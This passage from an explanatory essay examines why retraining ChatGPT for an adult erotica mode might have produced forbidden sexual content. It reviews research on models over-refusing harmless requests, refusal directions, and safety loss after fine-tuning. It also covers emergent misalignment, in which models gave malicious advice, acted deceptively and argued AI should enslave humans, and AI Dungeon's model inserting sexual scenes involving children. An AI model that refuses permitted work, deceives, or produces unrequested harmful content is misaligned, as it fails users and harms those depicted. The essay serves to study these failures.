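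Kim and Kim conclude that the stock refusal statement leads models to rely on superficial cues. Because the same sentence fits every harmful request, a model can learn to produce it without representing what is wrong with any particular request. Models trained with explanations that named the forbidden act answered 80 per cent of the safe prompts, compared with 66 per cent for generic explanations. If OpenAI trained its models to give one stock refusal to every kind of explicit request, those examples did not distinguish requests that were merely out of bounds for the product from abhorrent ones. OpenAI has not published enough of its training data to show whether it did this.

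### Why similar requests change together

A training step on one request changes parameters that the model also uses for others. Suppose that a small step makes refusal r more probable for harmful request x. For another request x′, the change is approximately

Δ log p(r | x′) ≈ η ∇log p(r | x′) · ∇log p(r | x)

where η is the size of the step. Each ∇ term is a gradient, a list that gives, for every parameter, how strongly a small change in it would affect the probability of the refusal. The product of the two lists is large when the same parameter changes would make refusal more likely for both requests. Whether x′ is harmful does not enter into the formula at all.

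Lu and colleagues estimated how much of this similarity comes from the requests themselves. They compared 25 toxic prompts, 25 that only seemed toxic and 25 ordinary ones, looking only at the first token of the reply, which largely determines whether the model refuses. The toxic and seemingly toxic prompts were highly similar and stayed so throughout fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model already treats the two kinds of prompt alike after pretraining, and that ordinary refusal training doesn't separate them.

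Their measurements during training fit this account. In the smallest model, the probability of refusal rose together for toxic and seemingly toxic prompts. It reached about 10 per cent even for ordinary prompts in the early and middle stages, although the model still answered them well. Oddly, the seemingly toxic prompts were more similar to ordinary prompts than the ordinary prompts were to one another, which Lu and colleagues tentatively attribute to imperfections in pretraining. The similarity measure evidently reflects something besides shared danger, and 25 prompts of each kind is a small sample.

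A developer might hope to solve the problem by adding correctly answered examples of the requests that the model wrongly refuses. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, ask why models may still refuse harmless requests after such training. They track the margin between a refusal and a helpful answer to the same harmless request:

m(x) = log p(refusal | x) − log p(answer | x)

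A training step on harmful examples makes the model more likely to refuse a harmless request, relative to answering it, if the step's gradient is more similar to the refusal's gradient than to the answer's. Gradients from harmful examples are very similar to one another, perhaps because the refusals are so repetitive, so they add up, whereas gradients from harmless examples point in many different directions. The harmful examples can therefore push the model towards refusing a harmless request even while another example in the same training set teaches it to answer.

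Chen and colleagues derived a condition that guarantees such a push and checked it on three open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. It held for 70.3 to 83.7 per cent of 200 harmless but risky-sounding requests, depending on the model and the stage of training. But their formula's predicted changes in margin correlated only weakly to moderately with the actual changes (0.24 to 0.37). Gradient similarity seems to influence over-refusal while leaving much of the variation unexplained, and Chen and colleagues do not present it as the only cause.

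They also examined the models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a language model computes from the previous layer's output. In plots of activations from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which has 32 layers, harmful requests and harmless ones that the model wrongly refused formed separate groups at layer 13 but increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. The plots compress thousands of dimensions into a few, so groups that overlap in a plot may still be separate in the model. But the result suggests that a model can represent the difference between two requests partway through its processing and still refuse both. If the same is true of ChatGPT, it could refuse a permitted love scene even if its activations represented the characters' consent.

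### Whether refusal has one internal direction or several

If a model has a single internal mechanism for refusing, developers will find it harder to change its refusals on only one topic. Researchers look for such a mechanism by calculating the difference between the model's average activations on requests it should refuse and on harmless requests. This difference is a direction in the space of possible activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one such direction in each model they studied and showed experimentally that refusal depended on it, for both harmful and harmless requests.

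*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) later complicated this. It computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal in three models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories ranged from hate speech and help with crimes to questions too incomplete to answer. The cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly distinct. Directions for refusals based on safety or content policy were closer to one another than to those for refusals caused by missing information or the model's own limitations.

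But when Joad and colleagues shifted the activations along each direction in turn, the behaviour changed in nearly the same way every time. The models refused more of both the harmful and the harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model phrased its refusal, for example as a moral objection or as a failure to understand. A finer breakdown of the activations in two of the models suggested that this happened because the categories shared a core of refusal features, to which each added some specialised ones. The 2024 and 2026 results therefore conflict less than the papers' titles do, since a shared core would behave much like a single direction in most experiments.

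*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two other findings that further complicate this account. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each mediate refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and for refusal. A model could therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it, and could presumably refuse a request it did not represent as harmful.

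If one shared mechanism produces all refusals, a developer cannot weaken it for erotica alone, because the change would also affect requests about weapons or child abuse. The developer would have to change what triggers the mechanism, so that explicitness alone no longer did but a character's age or lack of consent still did. If each topic has its own mechanism, the developer could weaken the one for sexual content without affecting refusals about weapons. That would not help much with the harder part of OpenAI's task, which is separating permitted erotica from forbidden sexual content, because both belong to the same topic. The 11 categories that Joad and colleagues studied include one for inappropriate subjects in general but none for sexual writing, so they don't distinguish consensual from non-consensual scenes.

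The separation that Zhao and colleagues describe seems more promising, because a developer could in principle keep the link between harmfulness and refusal and retrain only which sexual requests the model represents as harmful. This would work only if the model's representation of harm depended on age and consent rather than explicit vocabulary, which none of these studies tested.

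## Why training a model to stop refusing loosens nearby limits

If a model's refusals depend on features that permitted and forbidden requests share, training it to answer the permitted ones will also weaken its refusals of the forbidden ones. This is called spillover, a change in behaviour on requests that the training was not meant to affect.

Researchers have found that many kinds of fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can weaken refusals the training wasn't meant to change. In some experiments they have kept this effect small. No published experiment seems to have trained a model on lawful erotica and then measured whether it still refused forbidden sexual content. The evidence on OpenAI's problem therefore comes from related experiments.

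### The arithmetic of refusal in reverse

In the earlier toy model, forbidden request F and permitted request P share nine of their ten features, and the model refuses them 98 and 96 per cent of the time. Suppose the developer trains the model only on answering P, until B(P) is 5 per cent. P's score must fall from 3.2 to about −2.9. Nothing in the example marks p as the reason the request is allowed, so all ten of P's weights fall equally, by about 0.61 each. F loses that amount on nine of its features. Its score drops from 4 to −1.5 and B(F) from 98 to 18 per cent, although F never appeared in the new training.

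Suppose the developer also includes examples that refuse F. These push the shared weights in the opposite direction from the examples that answer P. If the two effects cancel out, the weight of p alone has to fall by about 6.1, ten times as far as before. The model can then answer P and still refuse F, but only if the training data contains enough examples in which p and f are the consistent difference between P and F.

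The gradient formula for real models also implies that if a small training step makes refusal more likely for two similar requests, the opposite step makes it less likely for both. Lu and colleagues saw refusals of toxic prompts and their harmless lookalikes rise together, so teaching a model to answer the lookalikes should make it refuse the toxic prompts less often.

### What fine-tuning does to earlier refusals

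Early evidence came from harmless training data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave it 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the replies for harmfulness. The share of replies with the worst possible score rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. For Llama 2, it rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent. Refusals on malware and fraud were consistently among those that weakened most.

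Qi and colleagues suggested two causes. New training may overwrite the model's earlier safety training, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, or training a model to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Adding 250 to 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers to about 20 per cent, still far above where it started. Training on a small number of explicitly harmful examples did much more damage than training on Alpaca, so a few forbidden stories left in a set of erotica could also do a lot of damage.

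Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) later deliberately trained two open models of about 7 billion parameters to stop refusing in one domain and measured refusals in six others, as reported in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*. The table gives refusal rates in per cent when the target was "safety", a broad group of harmful requests taken from public tests. The "mixed" columns are for training that also included refusals from the other domains.

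| Domain | Mistral before | Mistral after | Mistral mixed | Qwen before | Qwen after | Qwen mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94.0 | 25.8 | 27.7 | 98.0 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 17.0 | 99.0 | 93.0 | 5.0 | 75.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 45.0 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 34.5 | 85.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 93.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 62.0 | 85.0 |

Refusals about cybersecurity and bias collapsed even though the training didn't target them. Mixing refusals into the training data restored most of them, and Mistral ended up refusing far more cybersecurity prompts than it had originally. When the training targeted cybersecurity instead, refusals in other areas fell less. Mistral's fell from 94 to 75 per cent on safety and only from 96.5 to 90.5 per cent on bias.

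Mushtaq and colleagues found a matching pattern in Mistral's activations before the training. The safety domain overlapped with all the others, while cybersecurity overlapped mainly with safety. If spillover follows this overlap, an adult mode would probably cause more of it, because permitted erotica and forbidden sexual content presumably overlap more than any two of these domains do. They also tried a method that discouraged the models' own refusals without showing them any harmful answers. Refusals in other domains still fell, so the models can't simply have been copying harmful text.

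Only one of these experiments targeted sexual requests. In *Palette*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) relaxed refusals in one domain at a time in several open models. When they used plain fine-tuning to target sexual requests, Llama 3.1's refusals of them fell from 99.5 to 23.1 per cent. Its refusals on violence, hate, disinformation and illegal acts also fell, from about 99 or 100 per cent to between 76 and 88 per cent. Relaxing refusals on violence had a much stronger effect in the other direction, cutting refusals of sexual requests to 41 per cent.

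But plain fine-tuning also damaged the model generally. When sexual requests were the target, its score on a test of school maths fell from 75.9 to 25.5 per cent, and the same damage may explain some of the lost refusals. Tan and colleagues also treated sexual requests as a single domain to open, so their figures measure spillover from sexual content to other topics, not from permitted to forbidden sexual content.

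### Cases in which nearby limits held

Tan and colleagues' own method restricts the update to avoid affecting other domains. With it, Llama 3.1 refused only 15.7 per cent of sexual requests but still refused 88 to 95 per cent of requests in the other four domains, and its maths score hardly changed. They also tested a limit within a single topic, using a fictional game developer who was allowed mild verbal violence in characters' dialogue but no graphic violence. Llama 2's rate of correct responses rose from 46 to 88 per cent on permitted requests and fell only from 97.9 to 95.8 per cent on forbidden ones. This is encouraging for an adult mode, although distinguishing a shouted insult from a graphic killing is easier than judging whether a character has consented.

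López-Ávila and colleagues made the most precise measurement at a boundary between allowed and forbidden requests, using pairs of political requests in which one was legitimate and the other manipulative. Adding similar pairs to the training data cut refusals of the legitimate requests from 32.94 to 4.16 per cent and of the manipulative ones from 91.88 to 87.72 per cent. The share of manipulative requests that the model failed to refuse therefore rose by half, from about 8 to 12 per cent. A developer might accept that rise for political persuasion, but it would be intolerable for sexual content involving minors. The researchers trained the model to answer legitimate requests and refuse manipulative ones at the same time, whereas OpenAI may have had to reverse established refusals.

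The kind of refusals a developer mixes into the training data seems to matter more than the number. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues trained four small open models on behaviour that was appropriate in context. In one case, the models learned to recommend selecting animals by sex, which is normal in breeding. When later asked about people, for example in workplaces, they gave unacceptable answers 29.2 to 51.1 per cent of the time, up from 0.6 to 3.4 per cent. A model that learned to write explicit scenes about consenting adults could similarly carry that behaviour into forbidden stories.

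General safety tests barely detected the change. In a parallel experiment on privacy, adding general safety data did not reliably help, even at four times the amount of new training data, but adding examples from the affected domain helped substantially. Tan and colleagues found something similar when they left one forbidden domain at a time out of the training. Omitting an unrelated domain changed almost nothing, but omitting a closely related one weakened refusals. This suggests that training an adult mode to refuse bomb-making requests would do little to protect its limits on sexual content. The model would need examples of refusing stories that resemble the permitted ones.

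Limits that seem to have held may also have failed on prompts nobody tested. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues found that diluting bad training data, or following it with harmless training, can hide misbehaviour from general tests while the model still misbehaves on prompts that resemble the bad data. Keeping the update small doesn't guarantee that limits will hold either. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, researchers made a very small update to a single layer of a 14-billion-parameter model, and up to 21.5 per cent of its answers became misaligned. Tan and colleagues' update worked both because it was small and because of what it left unchanged.

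Preparing a model in advance for risky fine-tuning may also involve a trade-off. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) compared such defences and found signs that the ones that best kept the content harmless preserved fewer explicit refusals.

### Emergent misalignment and the characters a model can play

Shared features explain spillover between similar requests, but training can also change unrelated behavior. In the 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. In conversations that didn't involve code, the model then gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively and argued that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

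The effect depended on the apparent reason for the code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that it largely disappeared when the same insecure code was presented as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment* also distinguishes these models from "jailbroken" ones, which comply with harmful requests. In an adult mode, a model with loosened refusals writes a forbidden story when a user asks for one, whereas an emergently misaligned model may produce harmful output that nobody requested.

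Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. Fine-tuning on bad advice made several "misaligned persona" features more active. The most influential, which they called the toxic persona, responded to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

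On their account, a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of character. Training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would plausibly give it, so the model also shows their other behaviour. Two other results fit this account. Soligo (2025) reported that models misaligned by different datasets had learned nearly the same internal direction. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removing a few persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero.

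Whether training on erotica would do the same depends on the kind of character the examples imply. An assistant that writes a love scene for an adult who asked for one deceives nobody, so the examples resemble the security course more than the secretly insecure code. Wang and colleagues also tested a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every query and which presumably wrote sexual text on request. They found no general misalignment in it, though it had a few narrow faults, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. But this model had never been trained to refuse. ChatGPT's models had learned that the assistant declines explicit requests, so training them on examples in which it complies might strengthen a less scrupulous character. Nobody seems to have tested this.

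Erotica would be unusual training material for ChatGPT, and fine-tuning on unusual data has sometimes led models to give harmful answers even when the data was harmless. The forum post *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* describes a GPT model that was fine-tuned on innocuous answers about excrement and then occasionally gave dangerous replies, such as encouraging a user to mix household cleaning products. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that treats models as if they had human motives, reports a similar result in Llama 3.1.

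The content of the stories could also matter. Wang and colleagues found that text about dysfunctional relationships also activated the toxic persona feature. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in four open models to web stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Plenty of lawful erotica contains such themes.

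Emergent misalignment explains the press reports poorly, because they describe forbidden sexual scenes rather than malicious advice on unrelated subjects. OpenAI also knew that a little further training could fix such misalignment, since Wang and colleagues had removed nearly all of it from a model they had trained on insecure code by using just 120 examples of secure code.

### Experiments with profanity and fiction

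*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* began as an independent experimenter's plan to fine-tune a model on sexually explicit text. Many of the otherwise promising models did not refuse such requests regularly enough, so the experimenter switched to swearing. After training on about 2,000 factual answers rewritten with profanity, Llama 3.1 talked like someone who swears a lot. It was ruder and less coherent, but the experimenter judged only a small share of even its worst-rated replies to be clearly malicious. The model that graded the replies had marked many of them down for their language, although its instructions said that profanity was acceptable. A grader with a similar bias against explicit writing would exaggerate the harm done by training on erotica.

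Training on fictional characters has weakened refusals more clearly. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) covers 95 models, each fine-tuned to play one character. Their average safety score on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 98.46 to 74.78, and the size of the drop varied by character. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) varied the share of villains' dialogue in the training data from zero to half. As that share rose, the model became less safe and played its roles better.

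Fine-tuning on fiction can also change when a model tells stories. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a model trained on fantasy fiction sometimes imitated its training examples and drifted into a story when asked an ordinary question. Under some grading instructions, these stories were counted as illegal recommendations.

### Three explanations of OpenAI's reported failure

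The illegal scenarios that the Financial Times reportedly described could have come from spillover, from the model forgetting its earlier safety training, or from it imitating such scenarios in the new dataset.

An image generator provides an unusually clear example of fine-tuning that weakened a limit without showing the model the suppressed behaviour. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reports that FLUX.1 put a signature on a portrait only 3 per cent of the time when asked to. After fine-tuning on images that contained no signatures or text, it did so 25 per cent of the time. The model couldn't have learned this from the new images, so it must already have had the ability, and the training weakened whatever suppressed it. Light fine-tuning also brought back nudity in image models that had been trained to avoid it.

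To tell the three explanations apart in a language model, researchers could train three copies of it on different material and compare the results:

| Explanation | Carefully cleaned erotica | Ordinary non-sexual fiction | Uncleaned erotica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Answers more forbidden sexual requests; most other refusals hold | Little change | Much the same as with cleaned erotica |
| Forgetting | Refuses less on every topic | Refuses less on every topic | Refuses less on every topic |
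| Imitation | Little change | Little change | Puts forbidden scenes into stories even when the request was permitted |

Researchers could run the experiment without sexual material. They could train a model to refuse all stories about sport, then allow tennis while keeping boxing forbidden, and leave some boxing stories in one of the datasets. The results would probably be mixed, because the three causes can act together. A model whose refusals have weakened can also draw on forbidden material from pretraining, which would look like imitation of the new dataset even if that dataset contained no such material.

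The press reports best fit the imitation explanation, since The Next Web and heise online both tied the problem to the training data. No outlet reported that the models had become more likely to help with weapons or fraud. This is weak evidence against the forgetting explanation, because a newspaper might not have mentioned such a change in a story about erotica.

We don't know what OpenAI's testers asked for. If they requested an ordinary love scene and the model introduced incest, the dataset would probably be the cause. If they requested incest and the model complied, spillover or forgetting would be more likely. The experiments on other topics suggest that OpenAI should have expected some spillover even from a clean dataset, unless it also trained the model to refuse requests for forbidden stories that closely resembled the permitted ones.

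## Sorting forbidden material out of sexual training data

A developer needs examples of permitted erotica to teach a model to write it, and any large collection of sexual writing is likely to include forbidden stories. OpenAI reportedly had trouble with illegal material in its datasets, its models' outputs, or both. How hard it is to sort such a collection depends on where the text comes from and how much the developer needs.

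### Where the text could come from

The largest source is the web. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its main model of 2020, on about a trillion words of web text, two collections of books from the internet, and the English Wikipedia, according to Publishers Weekly (2020). OpenAI did not specify which books. It trained its first GPT model, in 2018, on about 7,000 unpublished books, including some romances.

Some online archives of amateur fiction also come with labels. Archive of Our Own, a large fan-fiction site, has standard warnings for rape and underage sex, but writers can choose not to use them. A developer who dropped every story with a warning would therefore still keep some that should have had one.

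Licensed novels have at least passed an editor, but they can still contain passages that break OpenAI's rules, since a licence only gives permission to copy the book. Publishers' categories don't identify those passages either, because they apply to whole books, and a novel sold as romance can contain a rape.

A developer could instead commission stories and give the writers its rules in advance. At an assumed rate of 10 cents a word, 10,000 stories of 2,000 words each would cost $2 million, which OpenAI could easily afford. Using another model to write the stories would be cheaper, but it must be a model that will write erotica, and it may add forbidden scenes that the new model then learns from.

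Users' conversations would show what adults request, but they would also contain a lot of material the developer wants to keep out. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that some users try to coax ChatGPT into writing fiction in which minors are sexualised or abused.

OpenAI has not disclosed which of these sources it used for the adult mode. In a letter to two US senators, Park (2024), who headed OpenAI's policy work in the United States and Canada, wrote that the company filters out "sexually explicit material, during model training". The letter is mostly about images, so this may not apply to text. If it does, the models OpenAI retrained had seen relatively little explicit writing, and the company would have needed new data to teach them to produce it. That would fit The Next Web's account, in which the illegal scenarios appeared when engineers used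 datasets with sexual content.

OpenAI says it detects and removes child sexual abuse and exploitation material from its training data so that its models do not develop the ability to produce it. It has not published how it does this for prose or how much it misses.

### How a filter works

Developers usually begin by having people label a sample of texts according to a written policy. They train a classifier on those labels, then use it to score how likely each text in the collection is to be forbidden. They discard every text that scores above a chosen threshold. Reviewers may then read a sample of what remains.

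O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe such a filter in unusual detail in *Deep Ignorance*, though theirs targeted biology that might help someone build a weapon. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 relevant documents. Pretraining documents with fewer than two of these terms, 91.58 per cent of the total, stayed in without further checks. In the full two-stage version, a small classifier trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples judged the rest. Running this version took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model on the data.

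The low-compute first stage would help much less with erotica than with biology. A word like "pathogen" is rare outside biology, but the words that make a sexual story forbidden may be as ordinary as "brother" or "fifteen". A list of explicit words would find the sexual stories on the web, but in a collection of nothing but erotica it would send nearly everything to the classifier.

The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used can process roughly 8,000 tokens at a time, so a developer would have to cut a novel into pieces, and the piece with the sex scene may not include the page that gives a character's age. Forbidden stories also get through when they use euphemisms or languages that are rare in the labelled sample, or when the labels are wrong, which is likely in disputed cases. O'Brien and colleagues avoided the labelling problem by using an existing test of dangerous biology to define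 what to remove, but they acknowledge that drawing the line in a real product usually leaves grey areas that people can exploit.

Developers have better tools for images than for text. They can recognise copies of known abuse images automatically, and classifiers for new ones are improving. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its latest image classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive images, which would mean fewer false accusations. But the classifier does not work on text, and matching against known files does little to detect fiction that nobody has catalogued.

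### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a developer collects 1,000,000 sexual stories, 30,000 (3 per cent) of which are forbidden. A filter catches 95 per cent of the forbidden stories and wrongly removes 5 per cent of the permitted ones. About 923,000 stories remain, of which 1,500, or roughly one in 615, are forbidden. The filter also discards 48,500 permitted stories, more than the 28,500 forbidden ones it catches.

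In symbols, if π is the share of forbidden stories at the start, m the filter's miss rate and f the share of permitted stories it wrongly removes, the forbidden share of what remains is

πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − f))

The developer can lower m by setting a stricter threshold, but f then rises at a rate that depends on the classifier. The first row of this table shows the filter just described, and all three rows use invented numbers.

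| Forbidden stories caught | Permitted stories wrongly removed | Forbidden stories left | Permitted stories left | Forbidden share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 1,500 | 921,500 | 1 in 615 |
| 99% | 20% | 300 | 776,000 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 99.9% | 50% | 30 | 485,000 | 1 in 16,000 |

Even the trade-off in the last row might seem acceptable, since 485,000 stories are still plenty. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much because enough data would remain. Their stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more key terms. This removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining data, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

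Researchers who removed certain biology from training data did not want the model to learn anything close to it. But with erotica, a strict filter first discards the permitted stories that most resemble forbidden ones, such as a love scene between parents whose children are asleep upstairs, or a survivor's first relationship after an assault. A model that never trains on such stories may keep refusing to write them. It also misses the examples that would show it most precisely where the limit is.

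A filter catches the blatant forbidden stories and misses those in which the age or the coercion is only implied. The model would therefore learn from 1,500 examples of the cases it will later have most trouble classifying. A second filter that was equally good and made unrelated mistakes would cut them to 75. In practice it would probably miss many of the same stories, because they are hard for any classifier trained on similar labels.

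It is hard to say how much harm 1,500 such stories would do, because the few harmful examples that did so much damage in Qi and colleagues' experiments were not scattered among hundreds of thousands of acceptable ones. The developer may not notice the problem. Reviewers who read 500 stories chosen at random from the filtered set have a 44 per cent chance of finding no forbidden ones.

Having people read every story would be more reliable, but at ten minutes each, one person would need about 77 working years to read the filtered set. Reading 10,000 stories would take less than one working year. Fine-tuning often needs only thousands of examples, so OpenAI could have afforded to have people check a set of that size several times. If sorting the data was a serious obstacle, OpenAI was probably working with a much larger collection, or its reviewers could not agree on what to remove.

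### AI Dungeon and the data beneath the data

OpenAI had already seen how training on unsorted stories could affect a product. In December 2019 Latitude, a Utah startup, launched AI Dungeon, a text game in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude had fine-tuned GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, on interactive stories from the web, and it added GPT-3 in July 2020. WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reported that OpenAI required most GPT-3 customers, but not Latitude, to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content.

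Players soon found that the game wrote sexual scenes fluently, and many valued it for that. Others complained that it introduced sexual themes unprompted, a problem one of the game's founders acknowledged within days of the launch. Latitude tried several remedies that targeted particular words. Its "safe mode" blocked suggestions containing certain words, but some players noticed that this improved the erotic writing, because the model used analogies and euphemisms instead. For a time, the company also automatically replaced the word "rape" with "respect".

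According to OpenAI, a new monitoring system revealed in April 2021 that some AI Dungeon players were typing words that led the game to write sexual encounters involving children. OpenAI told Latitude, the game's developer, to act immediately. Latitude gives a slightly different order of events in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*. It recalls that it learned of such stories in early 2021 and approached OpenAI itself, and that OpenAI then changed its policy to prohibit them. Latitude could either adopt OpenAI's filters, which blocked all sex and fantasy violence, or quickly build its own.

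Latitude built its own filter and promised that the game would still support adult content between consenting characters. ChatGPT's adult mode would later need much the same split. Players reported that the filter flagged an "8-year-old laptop". It also banned people automatically, some by mistake, and Latitude's staff read the private stories it flagged. After an outcry, the company stopped the manual review in August 2021.

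Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team that spring, described the episode in a 2025 New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. He did not name the game, but his description fits AI Dungeon. Some of the sexual fantasies involved children or violent abductions, and Adler recalled that users started some of these and the AI started others. After months of debate, OpenAI prohibited erotic uses of its models. Adler wrote that the main worry was users' intense attachment to chatbots, rather than the erotica itself.

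Nobody seems to have published a figure for how much of this the players asked for and how much the model introduced. The best-known figure for sexual content comes from a player who found a security flaw that exposed every story in the game. The player downloaded several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April 2021 and analysed 188,000 of them. According to WIRED, 31 per cent contained words that suggested explicit sex. Adler also cited an analysis, quite possibly the same one, which found that more than 30 per cent of conversations were lewd.

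The count does not distinguish the player's words from the model's, or permitted scenes from forbidden ones. It may also understate what the model introduced, because players could delete suggestions they disliked. Still, such a high share and the dedicated channels where players discussed adult content suggest that players wanted much of the sexual material.

The evidence that the model introduced forbidden scenes relies less on numbers but is hard to dismiss. In the game's first months, players noticed that the model sometimes wrote children into sexual scenarios. Community members later found what Latitude called "unsafe data" in the stories it had used for fine-tuning, and Latitude confirmed this as a likely cause. The company removed the material and trained a new model, but the problem continued. On further review, Latitude found that OpenAI's base model also contained unsafe data.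 Latitude also said it had in some cases banned players for text that the AI had written.

The worst case for the adult mode is that a user asks for a scene between adults and gets a forbidden one. AI Dungeon shows that this can happen even when no refusals have been weakened, because it used GPT-3, which had no refusal training at the time. ChatGPT's later models do have refusal training, so the comparison is imperfect. OpenAI employees warned that erotic chats might become increasingly extreme, according to The Decoder's account of the Wall Street Journal's March 2026 investigation. That escalation, too, could come from users, from the model, or from each encouraging the other.

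### Whether cleaner pretraining data would be enough

Latitude's second discovery suggests filtering the pretraining data as well. O'Brien and colleagues tested this for dangerous biology by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered models learned far less of the removed material, and on one type of question they did no better than chance. They also relearned it slowly, withstanding further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as models protected only by post-training could withstand.

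The filtered models could still answer questions well when the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt. A user of an adult mode supplies much of the story in the request, including whatever makes it forbidden, so the model would not need to have been trained on anything like it.

Filtering may also work less well for this kind of content. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for harmful text, and these were not consistently harder to push into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small number of documents, but not a propensity such as being abusive, which requires no special facts. This is a hypothesis fitted to a handful of results. If it is right, forbidden fiction probably belongs with the propensities, because writing it doesn't take expertise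 the way writing a lethal protocol does. A model that can write a love scene and knows what siblings are already has what it needs to write about incest.

Models routinely combine things they learned separately. A model trained on perfectly filtered erotica could therefore combine explicit writing about adults with what it knows about children from school stories and parenting advice. The Safety by Design principles, a set of child-safety commitments led by the non-profit Thorn, warn of this ability in generative models. Park's letter lists the principles among the commitments that OpenAI has signed.

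A model can learn to combine sexual content with children even if a filter has removed every training story that does so, because it can still learn about each from separate stories. A company that makes an image generator can respond by leaving either sexual images or pictures of children out of the training data. OpenAI could not leave out either kind of material for an adult mode, because ChatGPT would need sexual text to learn to write erotica and has to be able to discuss children with parents and teachers.

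Removing too much material may even make a model harder to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on the same clean web text. They added posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abusive language, which made up between 0 and 25 per cent of each copy's data. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table compares toxicity scores on prompts about minority groups, from 0 (least toxic) to 100 (most toxic).

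| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan data | 10% 4chan data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Fine-tuning on good replies | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Training on preferred and rejected replies | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering of activations | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering of activations | 19.82 | 2.63 |

Steering means shifting the model's activations away from a "toxic" direction while it generates text. Before correction, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained on clean data. After every type of correction it was less toxic, though the difference was small for ordinary fine-tuning. Strong steering also made it noticeably worse at predicting normal text. The benefit of steering shrank again once 4chan made up more than about 10 per cent of the training data.

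Li and colleagues explain this with a measure they call entanglement. If the unit vector vᵢ is the direction in which a model represents feature i, the entanglement of that feature is

Eᵢ = maxⱼ |vᵢ · vⱼ|, for all j other than i

A high value means that at least one other feature points in nearly the same direction or exactly the opposite one, so suppressing the first feature also disturbs the second. In a toy model with more features than dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than common ones, and adding examples of the rare features reduced their entanglement. Olmo-1B also showed signs of representing toxicity more distinctly after training on 4chan data. A model trained on almost no text about sexual coercion might likewise represent it much as it represents sex in general, in which case training the model to avoid coercion would also suppress sexual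 content in general.

The experiment falls far short of justifying the inclusion of forbidden stories, because it used a model with about a billion parameters, an automated toxicity rating and rude forum posts, and did not study sexual content. OpenAI also could not responsibly test the idea on sexual content involving minors, which it has pledged to remove. It could instead use court reports, research on abuse and survivors' factual accounts, which might teach a model to recognise abuse without giving it explicit scenes to imitate. OpenAI has more freedom with lawful fiction about rape involving only adult characters. It could keep such novels in the pretraining data, where the model learns what coercion is, but leave them out of the much smaller set of stories that show it what to write for users.

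## Training methods that draw a finer line

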